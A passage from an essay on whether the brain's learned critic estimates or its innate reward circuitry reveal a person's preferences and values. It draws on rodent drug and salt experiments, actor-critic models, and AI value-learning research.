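There is also evidence that ordinary reward-related dopamine trains policies more directly than values. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), Coddington, Lindo and Dudman tracked the movements of thirsty mice as they learned that a sound preceded water. The size of a mouse's early dopamine responses to the water was related to how its behaviour developed, but not to how a value-like response to the sound developed. The researchers proposed that dopamine sets how fast the animal learns from its actions and isn't the error signal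 itself. If so, the critic's errors don't train the actor in the way Herd and his commenter both assume.

### Whether the brain computes economic values

Hayden and Niv go further and question whether the brain normally chooses by computing values at all. By "value" they mean an item's worth on a single numerical scale that applies to everything, including food, money and free time. They say this corresponds to the worth of a single reward, not to V, the sum of future rewards. Their argument is therefore compatible with the brain having a critic, and the actor-critic model is their main example of how an agent could choose well without assigning a value to each option.

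They argue that such values are often unnecessary. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to know exactly what either is worth, since a thirsty person wants the orange and a person with somewhere to go needs the car. For harder choices, people can compare options one feature at a time and stop when one is clearly better. Honeybees choose a nest site without any bee working out its total worth. Each scout samples three or four of about 20 relevant features, estimates them badly, and recruits other bees if the site seems good enough. The swarm's decision comes mostly from competition between growing groups of supporters.

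Human preferences are also less consistent than we would expect if people valued options on a single scale. People give different answers depending on how they are asked what they prefer, and experimenters can change a preference just by directing attention to one of the options. Hayden and Niv take seriously the view that people construct their preferences when they choose, rather than looking up stored values.

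The brain recordings are ambiguous too. In 1999, Tremblay and Schultz reported recordings from neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that many researchers associate with value. The neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These responses resemble a relative preference more than a fixed value, though later experiments found more stable responses in some conditions. Hayden and Niv suggest testing whether neurons respond to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice as they do to one offer of 0.10 ml, which they should if they encode value on a true common scale. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested this.

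Their most general objection is that researchers have no measure of value independent of choice. Neurons that follow an animal's choices perfectly might represent either value or preference. To tell which, a researcher would need a case where the two differ and some other way of knowing the animal's values in that case. Herd faces this difficulty too. If researchers identify the critic's estimates by looking for activity that matches preferences, they will inevitably find that the estimates match preferences.

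The best reply comes from experiments that change the supposed value signals directly. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Ballesta and colleagues applied electrical current to the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. A weak current shifted choices predictably, as if it had raised the value of particular offers, while a strong current made choices more erratic. These neurons evidently help produce the choice rather than just record a decision already made elsewhere in the brain. However, the researchers inferred the change in value from the change in choice, so a skeptic could still say that the current altered a preference.

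Another reply is that some recordings can distinguish the value of an action from the tendency to take it. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* used the sum of two action values as a proxy for the value of the situation, and their difference as a proxy for the policy. Most neurons that tracked an action's value also tracked the sum, the difference or both. But a small number, in the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus, tracked only an action's value, which makes it harder to claim that apparent action-value signals merely reflect the policy.

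The picture experiments also suggest that healthy people use more than a policy to choose. Given a picture that often won and one that often avoided a loss, a learner with only a policy would have chosen the winning picture half the time, and healthy people chose it more often than that. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, so the disagreement is largely about how often it does.

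### Rats that turn down drugs

In many experiments where rats repeatedly press a lever for a drug, the rats have no worthwhile alternative. Their lever pressing therefore doesn't show that they prefer the drug to everything else.

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir, Serre and colleagues gave rats a choice between intravenous cocaine and calorie-free water sweetened with saccharin. They found that 94% of the rats preferred the sweet water, and higher doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), Cantin and colleagues reported that even among the rats that had used the most cocaine, fewer than 15% kept choosing the drug when they could have something sweet.

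This result shows that we cannot infer a preference from a strong response to a drug, or from a strong tendency to work for it, unless we also know the alternatives. It does not refute Herd, because the rats' critics may assign a high value to cocaine and a higher one to sweet water.

The result is still puzzling, because cocaine raises dopamine more than sweet water does. One explanation is that rats taste the saccharin immediately, while injected cocaine takes several seconds to reach the brain and raise dopamine. Suppose cocaine is worth 10 and sweet water 6. If each second of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, cocaine that takes six seconds to act is worth only about 5.3 at the moment of choice. Canchy and colleagues tested this idea in *Pharmacokinetics trumps pharmacodynamics during cocaine choice* (2021) and reported that rats shifted towards cocaine when the sweet water was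 also delayed.

Lenoir, Cantin and colleagues found in *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013) that the share of rats preferring heroin to sweet water rose from 11% to 51% as their past heroin consumption increased. The commenter on Herd's essay expected that kind of change in himself if he became addicted. We can't tell from the rats' choices alone whether their critics, their actors or both had changed.

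In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues trained rats to take methamphetamine or heroin, then let them choose between the drug and a short time with another rat. The rats chose the other rat almost every time, even when they had earlier met the researchers' criteria for addiction. When the researchers delayed the meeting or punished the rats for choosing it, some went back to the drug.

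## Whether the critic decides when people plan ahead

Herd's best answer to the heroin objection is that the critic's estimates control the decision when people imagine what a plan would lead to. If he is right, then when someone who has never used heroin thinks about it and refuses it, the refusal is not evidence that their preferences differ from those estimates.

### From a proposal to a decision

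Herd had worked out the steps of such a decision before he wrote the essay. Herd, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making*, built a computer model of choices that are unfamiliar and take a second or more. It has four stages:

1. Areas of the cortex settle on one candidate plan, guided by past learning and the present situation.
2. Other areas predict what the plan would lead to. The brain can skip this stage, which takes time but usually improves the decision.
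3. The basal ganglia accept or reject the plan, depending on how much reward has followed similar predictions in the past. After a rejection, the cortex proposes another plan.
4. Once the person has acted, the critic compares the outcome with what it expected. The resulting dopamine signal trains the parts of the brain that propose plans and the parts that accept them.

Recordings from monkeys provide some evidence that brains consider options one at a time. In 2016 Rich and Wallis trained a computer program to recognise, from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which of two options a monkey's neurons were representing. When the signal for one option was strong, the signal for the other was weak, as if the neurons were alternating between them. But the monkeys didn't have to imagine distant consequences to make their choice, so this is stronger evidence for considering options in turn than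 for the prediction stage.

Suppose a friend offers heroin to a man who has never used it. His world model predicts a high, followed by withdrawal and ruin. Say the predicted reward of the high is +10 and the critic's estimate for the life that follows is −30. Without discounting, the estimate for the whole plan is 10 − 30 = −20. The estimate for declining is 0, so he declines. If he thinks only of the high, the estimate is +10 and he accepts.

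Herd describes this as a rough sum of the critic's estimates, but only one of the two numbers can be a V. V covers all the reward expected from a situation onwards, so adding a V for taking the drug to a V for withdrawal would count the withdrawal twice. A planner should add up the rewards it predicts along the imagined path, plus a single V for the point where it stops imagining. The planning agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* therefore learns to predict both the reward at each step and all the reward to come.

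The result also depends on how likely and how distant the person thinks the ruin is. The table keeps the same two values and changes only what he imagines. The 23% is the share of heroin users in the American household survey who had become dependent.

| What he imagines after the high | Calculation | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | +10 | Accept |
| Certain ruin | 10 − 30 | −20 | Decline |
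| A 23% chance of ruin | 10 − 0.23 × 30 | +3.1 | Accept |
| Certain ruin ten steps away, with γ at 0.9 | 10 − 0.349 × 30 | −0.5 | Decline |
| Certain ruin eleven steps away, with γ at 0.9 | 10 − 0.314 × 30 | +0.6 | Accept |

Many people refuse heroin even though they don't think it would certainly ruin them. If they decide in this way, they must either rate ruin much lower than −30 (at a 23% chance, below about −43) or overestimate the risk. They may also not be calculating, since someone with a rule against taking heroin doesn't need to work out what one evening would be worth.

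Valuing the high at +10 favors the commenter's argument, because a person who has never taken heroin may not expect much from it. If we use 0 instead, the whole plan comes to −30 and the high alone to 0. Herd's reply therefore doesn't depend on heroin appealing to that person.

### Which estimate counts

Heroin is a counterexample to Herd only if "the critic's estimate" means the response to the drug alone, because the never-user then declines something rated at +10. The estimate for the whole plan is −20, which is consistent with his refusal. The definition of V favours the whole-plan reading, since a well-trained critic's V for taking heroin would include the withdrawal, and a figure for the drug's immediate effect is only a prediction of r. The commenter, however, was talking about how the critic would respond if he took the drug, which is closer to the drug-alone reading.

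But Herd's reply attributes to the critic what the world model contributes. Suppose two men have identical critics, but only one has heard of withdrawal. His estimate for the plan is −20, so he refuses, while the other man's is +10, so he accepts. Someone who knew everything about their critics but nothing about their beliefs could not tell which man would refuse.

The 2021 model also differs from what Herd wrote two years later. In the model, the basal ganglia, which Herd counts as the actor, accept or reject the plan, and the critic does its work afterwards. The commenter could cite this in his own favour, since he had said that his not valuing heroin is in the actor. Herd could answer that this actor judges predicted outcomes by their history of reward, much as a critic does. I think that is a fair answer, but it makes the claim that "the critic" is in charge depend on which parts of the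 brain we call the critic.

Herd and colleagues also tested a version of the model that predicted a result's value without predicting the result itself. It decided faster but did badly with new combinations of situation and goal. In another simulation, the model learned about risks from other people's experiences, and how readily it took risks varied with the public awareness campaign. A never-user's estimate of −30 could come from this kind of learning, though a simulation can't measure how much people learn from real campaigns.

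### Byrnes's assessors and innate circuits

In Steve Byrnes's theory, only one of the learned Thought Assessors corresponds to the critic. It predicts how good a thought will turn out to be overall, while hundreds of others predict particular bodily reactions, such as salivating, tensing up or feeling sick. Innate circuits combine these predictions into what Byrnes calls valence. A thought with high valence persists and can lead to action, while one with low valence is replaced by another thought.

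In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes guesses that the critic takes up about 20% of the extended striatum (the striatum and some related structures) in rodents, while each of the other predictors takes up a tiny fraction of 1%. Despite the critic's size, the innate circuits can override its prediction or adopt it unchanged, and Byrnes suspects that they often do something in between, such as taking a weighted average. Suppose the critic predicts +4 for a plan, the innate circuits calculate −6 because another predictor forecasts nausea, and the two figures are weighted equally. The average is −1, so the person drops the plan even though the critic's prediction was positive. On this theory, Herd's claim about planning is true only to the extent that the innate circuits adopt the critic's prediction.

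Byrnes and Herd do agree that people judge a plan by what they have learned so far, not by the reward it would actually bring. The reward circuitry responds to actual events, so people can't use it to check how rewarding an imagined event would be. Someone may expect to be bored by a film the second time and then enjoy it even more, but he has only that expectation when he decides whether to watch it. Byrnes's indifference to cocaine is another example.

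*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* retells an experience of this kind that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine, and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon, relying on an estimate of its value from before he was sick. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

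Byrnes's explanation is that predictions of bodily reactions fade quickly as an outcome becomes more distant, while the critic's overall estimate still covers outcomes much further off. In 2026 he added that this was too simple for people, because after gagging, Dickinson would probably have felt his stomach churn just thinking about watermelon. If the explanation is even partly right, a person may judge heroin differently when thinking about next month than when a lit pipe is in front of him.

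### Working for food they do not want

Experimenters can reproduce Dickinson's mistake in rats. In an outcome devaluation experiment, they train a rat to work for a food and then make the food less attractive, often by letting the rat eat until it is full. They then let it work again but deliver no food, so it can't discover during the test that the food has lost its appeal. An actor with only stored action preferences would work as much as before, so a rat that works less must be taking account of the outcome.

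*Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan, 2001) discusses an experiment in which Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for food pellets. When the rats were full, they performed the second action much less than hungry rats did, but they performed the first just as often. Some rats that had eaten a few of the pellets while full before the test were also unwilling to perform the first action.

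So the rats had to find out that the pellets were unappealing on a full stomach before this affected an action two steps away from the food. This supports one part of Herd's reply, that plans depend on learned estimates. It also shows that such an estimate can be a bad guide to what the animal wants, because a full rat that performs the first action is working towards food it won't take the next step to get.

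The difference is more obvious in an earlier study by Balleine, in which rats pressed a lever to gain access to a food tray and then had to push open a flap to reach it. Rats trained hungry and tested full pressed the lever often but rarely went to the tray, while those trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but went to the tray often. An observer who recorded only lever presses would conclude that the full rats wanted the food more, the opposite of what someone watching only the flap would conclude.

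Experiments with drinks gave similar results. Rats learned, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for pellets. When they were later thirsty, they favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. They didn't need this experience if the sugar water was very dilute. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that it tasted like plain water, which the rats had been drinking when thirsty all their lives. If so, the rats' estimate for plain water generalised to the new drink, much as a liking for painkillers might generalise to heroin.

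### The salt-deprived rats

In all these experiments, a learned estimate stays the same until new experience changes it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a case in which the animals' behaviour changed first. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson.)

In one experiment, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound before a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into a rat's mouth. A second lever came before a sugar solution, and nothing followed a third. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

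After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the 12 rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of a severe lack of salt. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, although they had not tasted salt since the injections. The sugar lever became no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Several days later, after the rats had been able to eat as much salt as they needed, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

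After 50 unpleasant mouthfuls, a critic would have learned a clearly negative estimate for the salt lever, and nothing had happened since to correct it. Yet the rats were drawn to the lever. If preferring something means being drawn to it, these rats are a better counterexample to Herd than the never-user, whose refusal is consistent with his low estimate.

### Why a standard critic cannot explain the change

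Dayan had identified the problem twelve years earlier, using an experiment in which Berridge and Schulkin gave rats sugar water and salt water, one flavoured bitter and the other sour. They then made the rats short of salt for the first time. When offered the two flavours in plain water, the rats preferred the one that had been paired with salt.

Treating the state of the body as part of the situation would not let the standard critic explain this result. "Lever while short of salt" would then have its own V, but the rats had never been in that situation, so the critic could not have learned that V. If the lever's V in the normal state is −5, its V in the new state would be either at its starting value, say 0, or close to −5 if the critic generalised from the normal state. Neither value would attract the rat. The prediction error could make V positive, but only after the rat had tasted salt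 in its new state, and the rats changed their behaviour before that.

Dayan therefore adds a second, hard-wired evaluation. A cue comes to evoke the outcome it predicts, and innate circuits evaluate that outcome according to the body's current needs. V is the sum of this hard-wired part and a learned part that makes up the difference. In his simulations, the hard-wired part is larger when the cue comes shortly before the outcome.

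Suppose that for a hungry rat the total is 1 for both a cue just before food and a much earlier cue. The hard-wired part might supply 0.8 for the late cue and 0.1 for the early one. If the rat is then full and the hard-wired part drops to zero, the total falls to 0.2 for the late cue but only to 0.9 for the early one. That roughly matches the pattern in the two-action experiment, although Dayan adds a separate mechanism for choosing the first action, and this mechanism can take account of where the action leads.

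Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009):

present pull of a cue = r + log κ + γV(next)

r is the association the animal has learned, and κ (kappa) represents the present state of the body and brain. κ is 1 in the state in which the animal learned, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −3 and the animal expects nothing further, raising κ to 100 changes the computed value from −3 to about +1.6. The sugar lever did not become more attractive, so κ would have to be specific to salt. Two later papers, *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), also combine learned values with bodily needs. The second uses a function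 that measures how far the body is from its normal balance.

Byrnes explains the result with his assessors. The critic predicts something bad, another assessor predicts the taste of salt, and the innate circuits of a rat that needs salt override the critic. He thinks another explanation is possible but less likely. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times, and their feed probably tasted a little salty, so their critics might have learned something relevant and generalised from it. In that case, a standard critic could explain the result.

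The dopamine evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Robinson and Berridge found that when other rats were short of salt and saw the salt lever, a marker of neural activity rose by more than 450% in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) also reports that dopamine neurons respond to salt according to how much the animal needs it. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on the animals' appetite for salt. Dopamine in that region may therefore reflect the need for salt without causing the animal to seek it.

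Herd could accept this and count the innate evaluation as part of the critic. But he would then have to give up the idea that preferences are purely learned estimates of future reward, because part of salt's appeal would be innate.

He could also point out that the rats were not planning. Nibbling the lever brought them no salt, and this attraction is closer to "wanting" in Berridge's sense than to a considered choice. When rats have to work for salt, their behaviour looks less intelligent. In 1983 Dickinson and Nicholas trained two groups of rats in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. The lever opened the salt-water door for one group and the plain-water door for the other. When the rats were short of salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often. Byrnes suggests that just being in a cage where they had tasted salt made the rats readier to do whatever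 they were considering. The salt experiments are therefore strong evidence that something besides the critic's learned estimates can attract an animal, but much weaker evidence about a person who sits down and thinks about heroin.

### Choices that planning does not explain

People do many things without considering a plan, even if the critic judges every plan they do consider. Adams showed in 1982 that after extensive training, rats keep working for a food that the experimenter has devalued. Similarly, with practice, the model by Herd and colleagues considers fewer plans and relies more on whatever the cortex proposes first. A version that proposed plans at random could not form habits this way. It learned more slowly but dealt better with new situations.

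Habits may not be independent of the critic, though. Byrnes gives the example of someone who has walked to a shelf for candy so often that he finds himself walking there without thinking of candy. In Byrnes's account, the critic has come to assign a high value to the walk itself, so the habit still depends on the critic's estimate, but that estimate no longer depends on whether the person wants candy. Dayan noted that experiments had not established whether habits are completely automatic or still respond to motivation.

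The critic also produces no estimate for plans that never come up. On most evenings, for example, the never-user doesn't think of heroin, so his critic has no plan to evaluate. He still prefers not to take it, in the ordinary sense that people have preferences while asleep. Herd can say that the critic's past signals trained the cortex to propose other things, or that a preference is the estimate the critic would give if the plan came up. The second answer seems better, but it requires Herd to specify how the person would be thinking about the plan.

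Heroin, like Byrnes's sets of plates, can seem better or worse depending on how someone thinks of it. If the friend offers "something that will make you feel wonderful", the never-user may think only of the high and reach +10, but if the friend offers "heroin", he may think of withdrawal and reach −20. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that learning inevitably leaves such inconsistencies, because nobody has thought through all the connections between the things he knows. They may shrink over time, but they are not guaranteed to disappear.

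If a preference is whatever the critic estimates at the moment of choice, the man prefers heroin when he hears the first offer and prefers to go without when he hears the second. If a preference is instead the estimate he would reach after thinking of everything relevant he knows, he prefers to go without in both cases. Most people would choose the second account, because they would call it a mistake to accept heroin without thinking of withdrawal. But on that account, a person's preference can be an estimate his critic has never made.

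## What reward circuitry alone can reveal about a person's values

If a person can prefer something that his critic has never evaluated, measuring the critic will not always reveal his preferences. The commenter's claim about reward circuitry is simpler and easier to defend. Suppose a scientist could isolate the circuits that compute r from the rest of someone's brain, keep them working, and study them until she could predict their response to anything. The commenter says she would still lack information she needed to learn the person's values.

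She would have the person's reward function, the rule that gives the size of r for each outcome and each state of the body. She would know how much more reward sugar produces when the person is hungry, and how much reward heroin would produce in someone who had never taken it. But two people with the same reward function could still value different things.

### Twins with one reward function

Imagine twins, Ruth and Nora, whose reward functions are identical. As in the earlier example, an evening with a book brings either of them a reward of 1, and an evening on heroin brings 10. They also start with the same critic and actor. Ruth never takes heroin, while Nora takes it on 50 evenings in a row. The same update rules then give these numbers:

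| | Ruth | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from reading | 1 | 1 |
| Reward from heroin | 10 | 10 |
| Critic's estimate for heroin, V(H) | 0 | 9.95 |
| Critic's estimate at the choice point, V(C) | 1 | 9.67 |
| Action preference for reading | +3 | +3 |
| Action preference for heroin | −3 | +5.67 |
| Chance of choosing heroin tonight | 1 in 404 | 94% |

The scientist could learn only the first two rows from the reward circuitry, and they are the same for both twins. She could not tell from them that tonight one twin will almost certainly read and the other take heroin. If Nora is also happy to want the drug, the twins have different preferences on nearly every account of preference.

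In the model, Ruth would come to value heroin too if she tried it often enough. Someone could reply that the twins therefore share their values, but that reply, like Herd's remark about generalization errors, is based on what heroin would make her want instead of what she wants now.

In real twins, Nora's reward circuitry would probably change too, because long use of heroin weakens the body's response to it. An example without drugs avoids this problem. Suppose the twins find company equally rewarding, and Nora has a close friend, Maria, whom Ruth has never met. Nora would give up a lot for Maria. The reward circuitry may respond to affection, but nothing innate in it could distinguish Maria from other people.

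The argument assumes that reward comes from innate circuits. In 2026 the philosopher Paul de Font Reaulx contrasted this view, which he calls nativism, with the view that reward is the achievement of goals people acquire, such as truth or the well-being of their children. If the second view is right, Nora's friendship changes her reward function, and a scientist who could read that function might find Maria in it. But the scientist would be studying something Nora had learned, so the commenter's claim about innate circuitry would still be true.

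### Taking the critic as well

The scientist would do much better if she could also take the learned critic, since the table's third row distinguishes the twins. But she would need part of the cortex as well. The critic attaches its estimate of 9.95 to a pattern of brain activity, and she could not tell that the pattern stands for heroin without the world model that gives it this meaning.

Even then, the scientist could not infer from a high estimate for heroin what the person does. Suppose Ruth had received her 50 doses from a nurse and had never chosen one. Her critic's estimate for heroin would be 9.95, the same as Nora's, but her actor would have learned nothing about choosing it, so her chance of choosing it would still be 1 in 404. If she planned ahead instead, she would compare 9.95 with 1 and take the drug. The scientist therefore also needs to know whether Ruth acts from stored tendencies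 or plans ahead.

This helps with the dispute about whether an addict's new value is in the actor alone or in both components. In Nora's case both have changed, but with different effects. If the scientist removed Nora's critic, the actor would still choose heroin 94% of the time tonight. If she instead replaced the actor with a blank one, Nora would at first choose at random, but the critic would soon retrain her to choose heroin. After one evening with a book, the error would be 1 − 9.67 = −8.67, and the chance of heroin on the next evening would rise from 50% to 70%.

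In a healthy learner, the critic holds enough information to reconstruct much of the addiction. If heroin impairs the critic, as Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv proposed for cocaine, the commenter would be closer to the truth. Nobody has shown which of these descriptions fits human heroin users.

### How people divide up their options

Some values may appear in neither the rewards nor the learned estimates. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives the example of Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes that anyone should keep meat and dairy apart, and her feelings match her beliefs. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still thinks of a day as ending at sunset.

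Which question a person asks first can change what she eats, even if the reward from each dish stays the same. Suppose a menu has four dishes, and she would get a reward of 9 from spicy beef, 1 from mild beef, and 6 from either spicy or mild cheese. If she first chooses between beef and cheese by their average rewards, cheese wins by 6 to 5, and she eats a dish worth 6. If she first chooses between spicy and mild, spicy wins by 7.5 to 3.5, and she then orders the beef, worth 9.

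Aronowitz argues that such divisions are part of what a person values, not just traces of it. For a robot built to escape mazes, an engineer could work out the best way to divide the maze from the robot's rewards and the computation it needs, so the division would add nothing to what the rewards already showed. People's divisions have other sources. French speakers watching a film are more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changes direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs. Updating every old division whenever a value changed would also take a lot of mental work.

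The evidence shows that people divide up the world for reasons unrelated to their current rewards. It is less clear that Masha's question about lunch expresses a value. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether past values survive in this way, and Masha could reasonably call the question a habit of thought she has not yet lost. Either way, a scientist who knew only her rewards would wrongly expect her to order the beef.

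### Rewards that guide learning

The commenter had another reason to distinguish reward from values. A newborn's critic hasn't yet learned which situations lead to good results later, so innate rewards have to guide the child through stages that are useful mainly for what they lead to. He compared this to a curriculum.

Natural selection might favour such rewards because they can make learning much faster. Suppose a skill requires five correct choices in a row, with ten options each time. A learner that chose at random and received a reward only for the whole sequence would need 100,000 attempts on average to succeed once. If it received a small reward for each correct choice and then remembered that choice, it would need about 50 tries.

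Work on artificial learners supports the general idea. Singh, Lewis and Barto searched for reward functions that would make simulated animals most successful, and found that the best ones often rewarded useful steps as well as the final goal. Biologists similarly explain the innate appeal of food and play, which contribute to reproduction only indirectly.

According to the commenter, people need not value these steps for their own sake. A baby may find making new sounds rewarding, which helps her learn to talk, but as an adult she values conversation and has no interest in babbling. Someone who read her reward function as a list of her values would wrongly include babbling.

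But food and play are also counterexamples, because many adults value both for their own sake, whatever their evolutionary purpose. A guiding reward will disappear from someone's life only if it fades with practice, as the reward from novelty does, or if something better replaces it. The curriculum point therefore shows that a reward may fail to become a value, and a scientist would have to look at the person's later life to find out whether it became one.

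### Whether the reward function is still a good guide

Even if all of this is true, we might still be able to use reward functions to decide what would benefit people. In *AI alignment and human reward*, Butlin (2021) considers this possibility for AI systems that learn what humans value and then promote it. People value things in several ways, such as choosing them, desiring them or judging them good, so the designers have to decide which of these the system should learn.

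Butlin defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain things as valuable for the purpose of learning. It covers food, sex, some social contact, injury and illness, but not ice cream, books, sports or particular friendships, which people have to learn to value. This agrees with the twins example. But Butlin points out that the reward function is more fundamental than learned values, because people learn those values from it and could have learned different ones in different circumstances.

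His test is whether a life that scored highly on the reward function would be good for the person living it. Such a life would probably include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It would also include knowledge and achievement if, as some psychologists and computer scientists think, making progress in learning is itself rewarding.

Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. In the standard theory, reward reaches the learner from outside, but an animal's brain has to generate its own reward. The learner is therefore only part of the brain, and the reward circuitry is part of the learner's surroundings. A life of electrical stimulation to the right circuits could then count as excellent. If pleasure is what people find rewarding, so could a life in Robert Nozick's imaginary Experience Machine, which gives its users any experience they like while they float in a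 tank. People may also have several learning systems with different reward functions, or no learning system that the theory describes well.

Heroin illustrates the first worry. Given the numbers in the table, a system that maximised Ruth's reward would give her heroin every evening unless the harm lowered her reward by more than 9 an evening. Ruth would object, but her reward function would not include her objection. Butlin's optimistic case is more convincing for goods that people can obtain only by living well, such as real friendship.

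### Reward as evidence about values

John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed in 2024 that people treat reward signals as evidence about their own values and revise their opinions accordingly. For example, someone might enjoy escamoles, a Mexican dish, and conclude that they are good. He then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. On reflection, he decides that people are disgusted by insects whether or not the food is good, so he partly restores his first opinion.

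Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that he values a dish, and he is nine times as likely to enjoy it if he values it as if he doesn't. After enjoying it, he should be 90% confident that he values it. Now suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that he values heroin. He knows that the drug would produce a rush in him whether he valued it or not, so the rush is not evidence either way, and he should remain at 10%.

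*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares a drug rush to a fault in a television. If half the screen turns blue, a viewer assumes that the television is broken, not that half of the object on the screen has become a blue square. In the paper's view, a person's values are real to the extent that a consistent set of values would summarise most of that person's reward signals. The paper accepts that this is an empirical claim and that the signals might not fit any such summary.

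On this view, Nora may be wrong about what she values, but the reward circuitry alone would not show it. To discount the rush, she has to know that drugs interfere with reward, and that knowledge is in her world model. So the theory gives reward an important role in finding out what someone values, while supporting the commenter's claim that reward isn't enough.

One reader objected that some people say they value a drug and think it is wonderful, while others say it hijacks their reward system. The reader thought people choose between these descriptions according to whether they like the idea of themselves taking the drug. The reader also imagined someone who takes an allergy pill, becomes more and more tired, and eventually gives up on his work and wants to sleep. He may start by blaming the pill for his tiredness and end by treating sleep as what he really wants. Wentworth and Lorell's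 side replied that their account allows for this, because how much people value a thing can differ from how much they value themselves pursuing it.

That reply explains how the two attitudes can differ, but not which one should decide whether a signal is a fault. Another reader suggested that the rats that became attracted to salt when they needed it had valued a stable body all along. The answer was that an animal's values have changed if two sets of values summarise its rewards better than one. By that standard, fifty rewarding evenings might be a reason to say that Nora's values have changed, unless she already has grounds for leaving those evenings out.

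### Values that people learn from each other

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks that most human values are further removed from reward. In his account, people form concepts such as fairness and loyalty mainly by absorbing the language and customs around them. The brain then attaches good or bad associations to these concepts, partly through praise and blame. Innate rewards are strong when someone is cold or starving, but they give little guidance to a well-fed person deciding how to live. Such a person tends to fall back on his culture's norms.

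Millidge also expects associations to spread between ideas that people often hear together. If someone approves of one policy and his friends always mention it alongside another, he may come to approve of the second without considering it separately. This would help explain why people's opinions on unrelated political questions are so often correlated.

If he is right, the scientist would find very little of Ruth's adult outlook in her reward circuitry. Twins raised in different countries could share a reward function and still disagree about honour, religion and what makes a good career.

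Millidge calls his account speculative and expects many details to be wrong. A critic of the account pointed out that someone who is warm and well fed still cares about impressing his friends, and argued that this motive is as basic as hunger. The same critic doubted that words matter so much, since people can value one meaning of a word and not another, and often have trouble putting their values into words. These objections weaken the account's emphasis on language more than its claim that people learn their values. The monkeys that wanted early information about their water did not get that preference from language.

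### Reading objectives from the brain

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes using behaviour, anatomy and neural recordings to infer the brain's reward functions and its loss functions, which describe the errors that learning reduces. Engineers could then build the useful functions into AI systems and leave out those that lead to aggression or a desire for power, without having to copy human motivation exactly.

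The separation argument limits what such a project could deliver. A complete human reward function would describe what people are able to learn to value, but not what Ruth values. That may be enough to build an artificial learner that develops in a broadly human way, but not a system that acts on Ruth's behalf. The reward function would also contain both sympathy and aggression, so engineers would need a reason from outside it to keep sympathy and discard aggression.

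The work was still at an early stage in 2025 and 2026. In December 2025, *Reward Function Design* asked which reward functions would produce agents that are not ruthless, and suggested studying human social instincts as evidence that such functions exist. It made some progress on the underlying principle but gave no complete answer. De Font Reaulx's contrast between innate and acquired reward shows that in 2026 researchers had not even agreed on what to look for.

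### Why behaviour does not settle it

Observing people's choices may not make up for what reward circuitry leaves out, because a choice can have more than one explanation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI assistant that sees a woman named Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she hates them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

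More observations could resolve that doubt. If Alice learned that vegetables did nothing for her health and stopped eating them, the assistant would know she had been eating them for her health. But in 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that a more general problem remains no matter how much behaviour is observed. To infer what a person wants, an observer must also assume something about how the person turns wants into actions, and different assumptions, paired with different wants, can explain exactly the same actions.

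Ruth's refusal of heroin, for example, fits at least three explanations. She may want to avoid heroin and be good at getting what she wants. She may want heroin and always do the opposite of what would get it. Or she may want nothing at all and refuse mechanically. An observer can extend each explanation to cover everything Ruth does, including what she says about herself.

The last two are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that scientists can't reject them just by preferring simple explanations. An observer who has described everything Ruth does needs to add very little to say that she is perfectly rational, perfectly irrational or indifferent. A realistic account would have to describe her wants and her human weaknesses separately, so it is likely to be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that observers need assumptions about what counts as wanting or as a mistake, and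 can't get these from observation alone.

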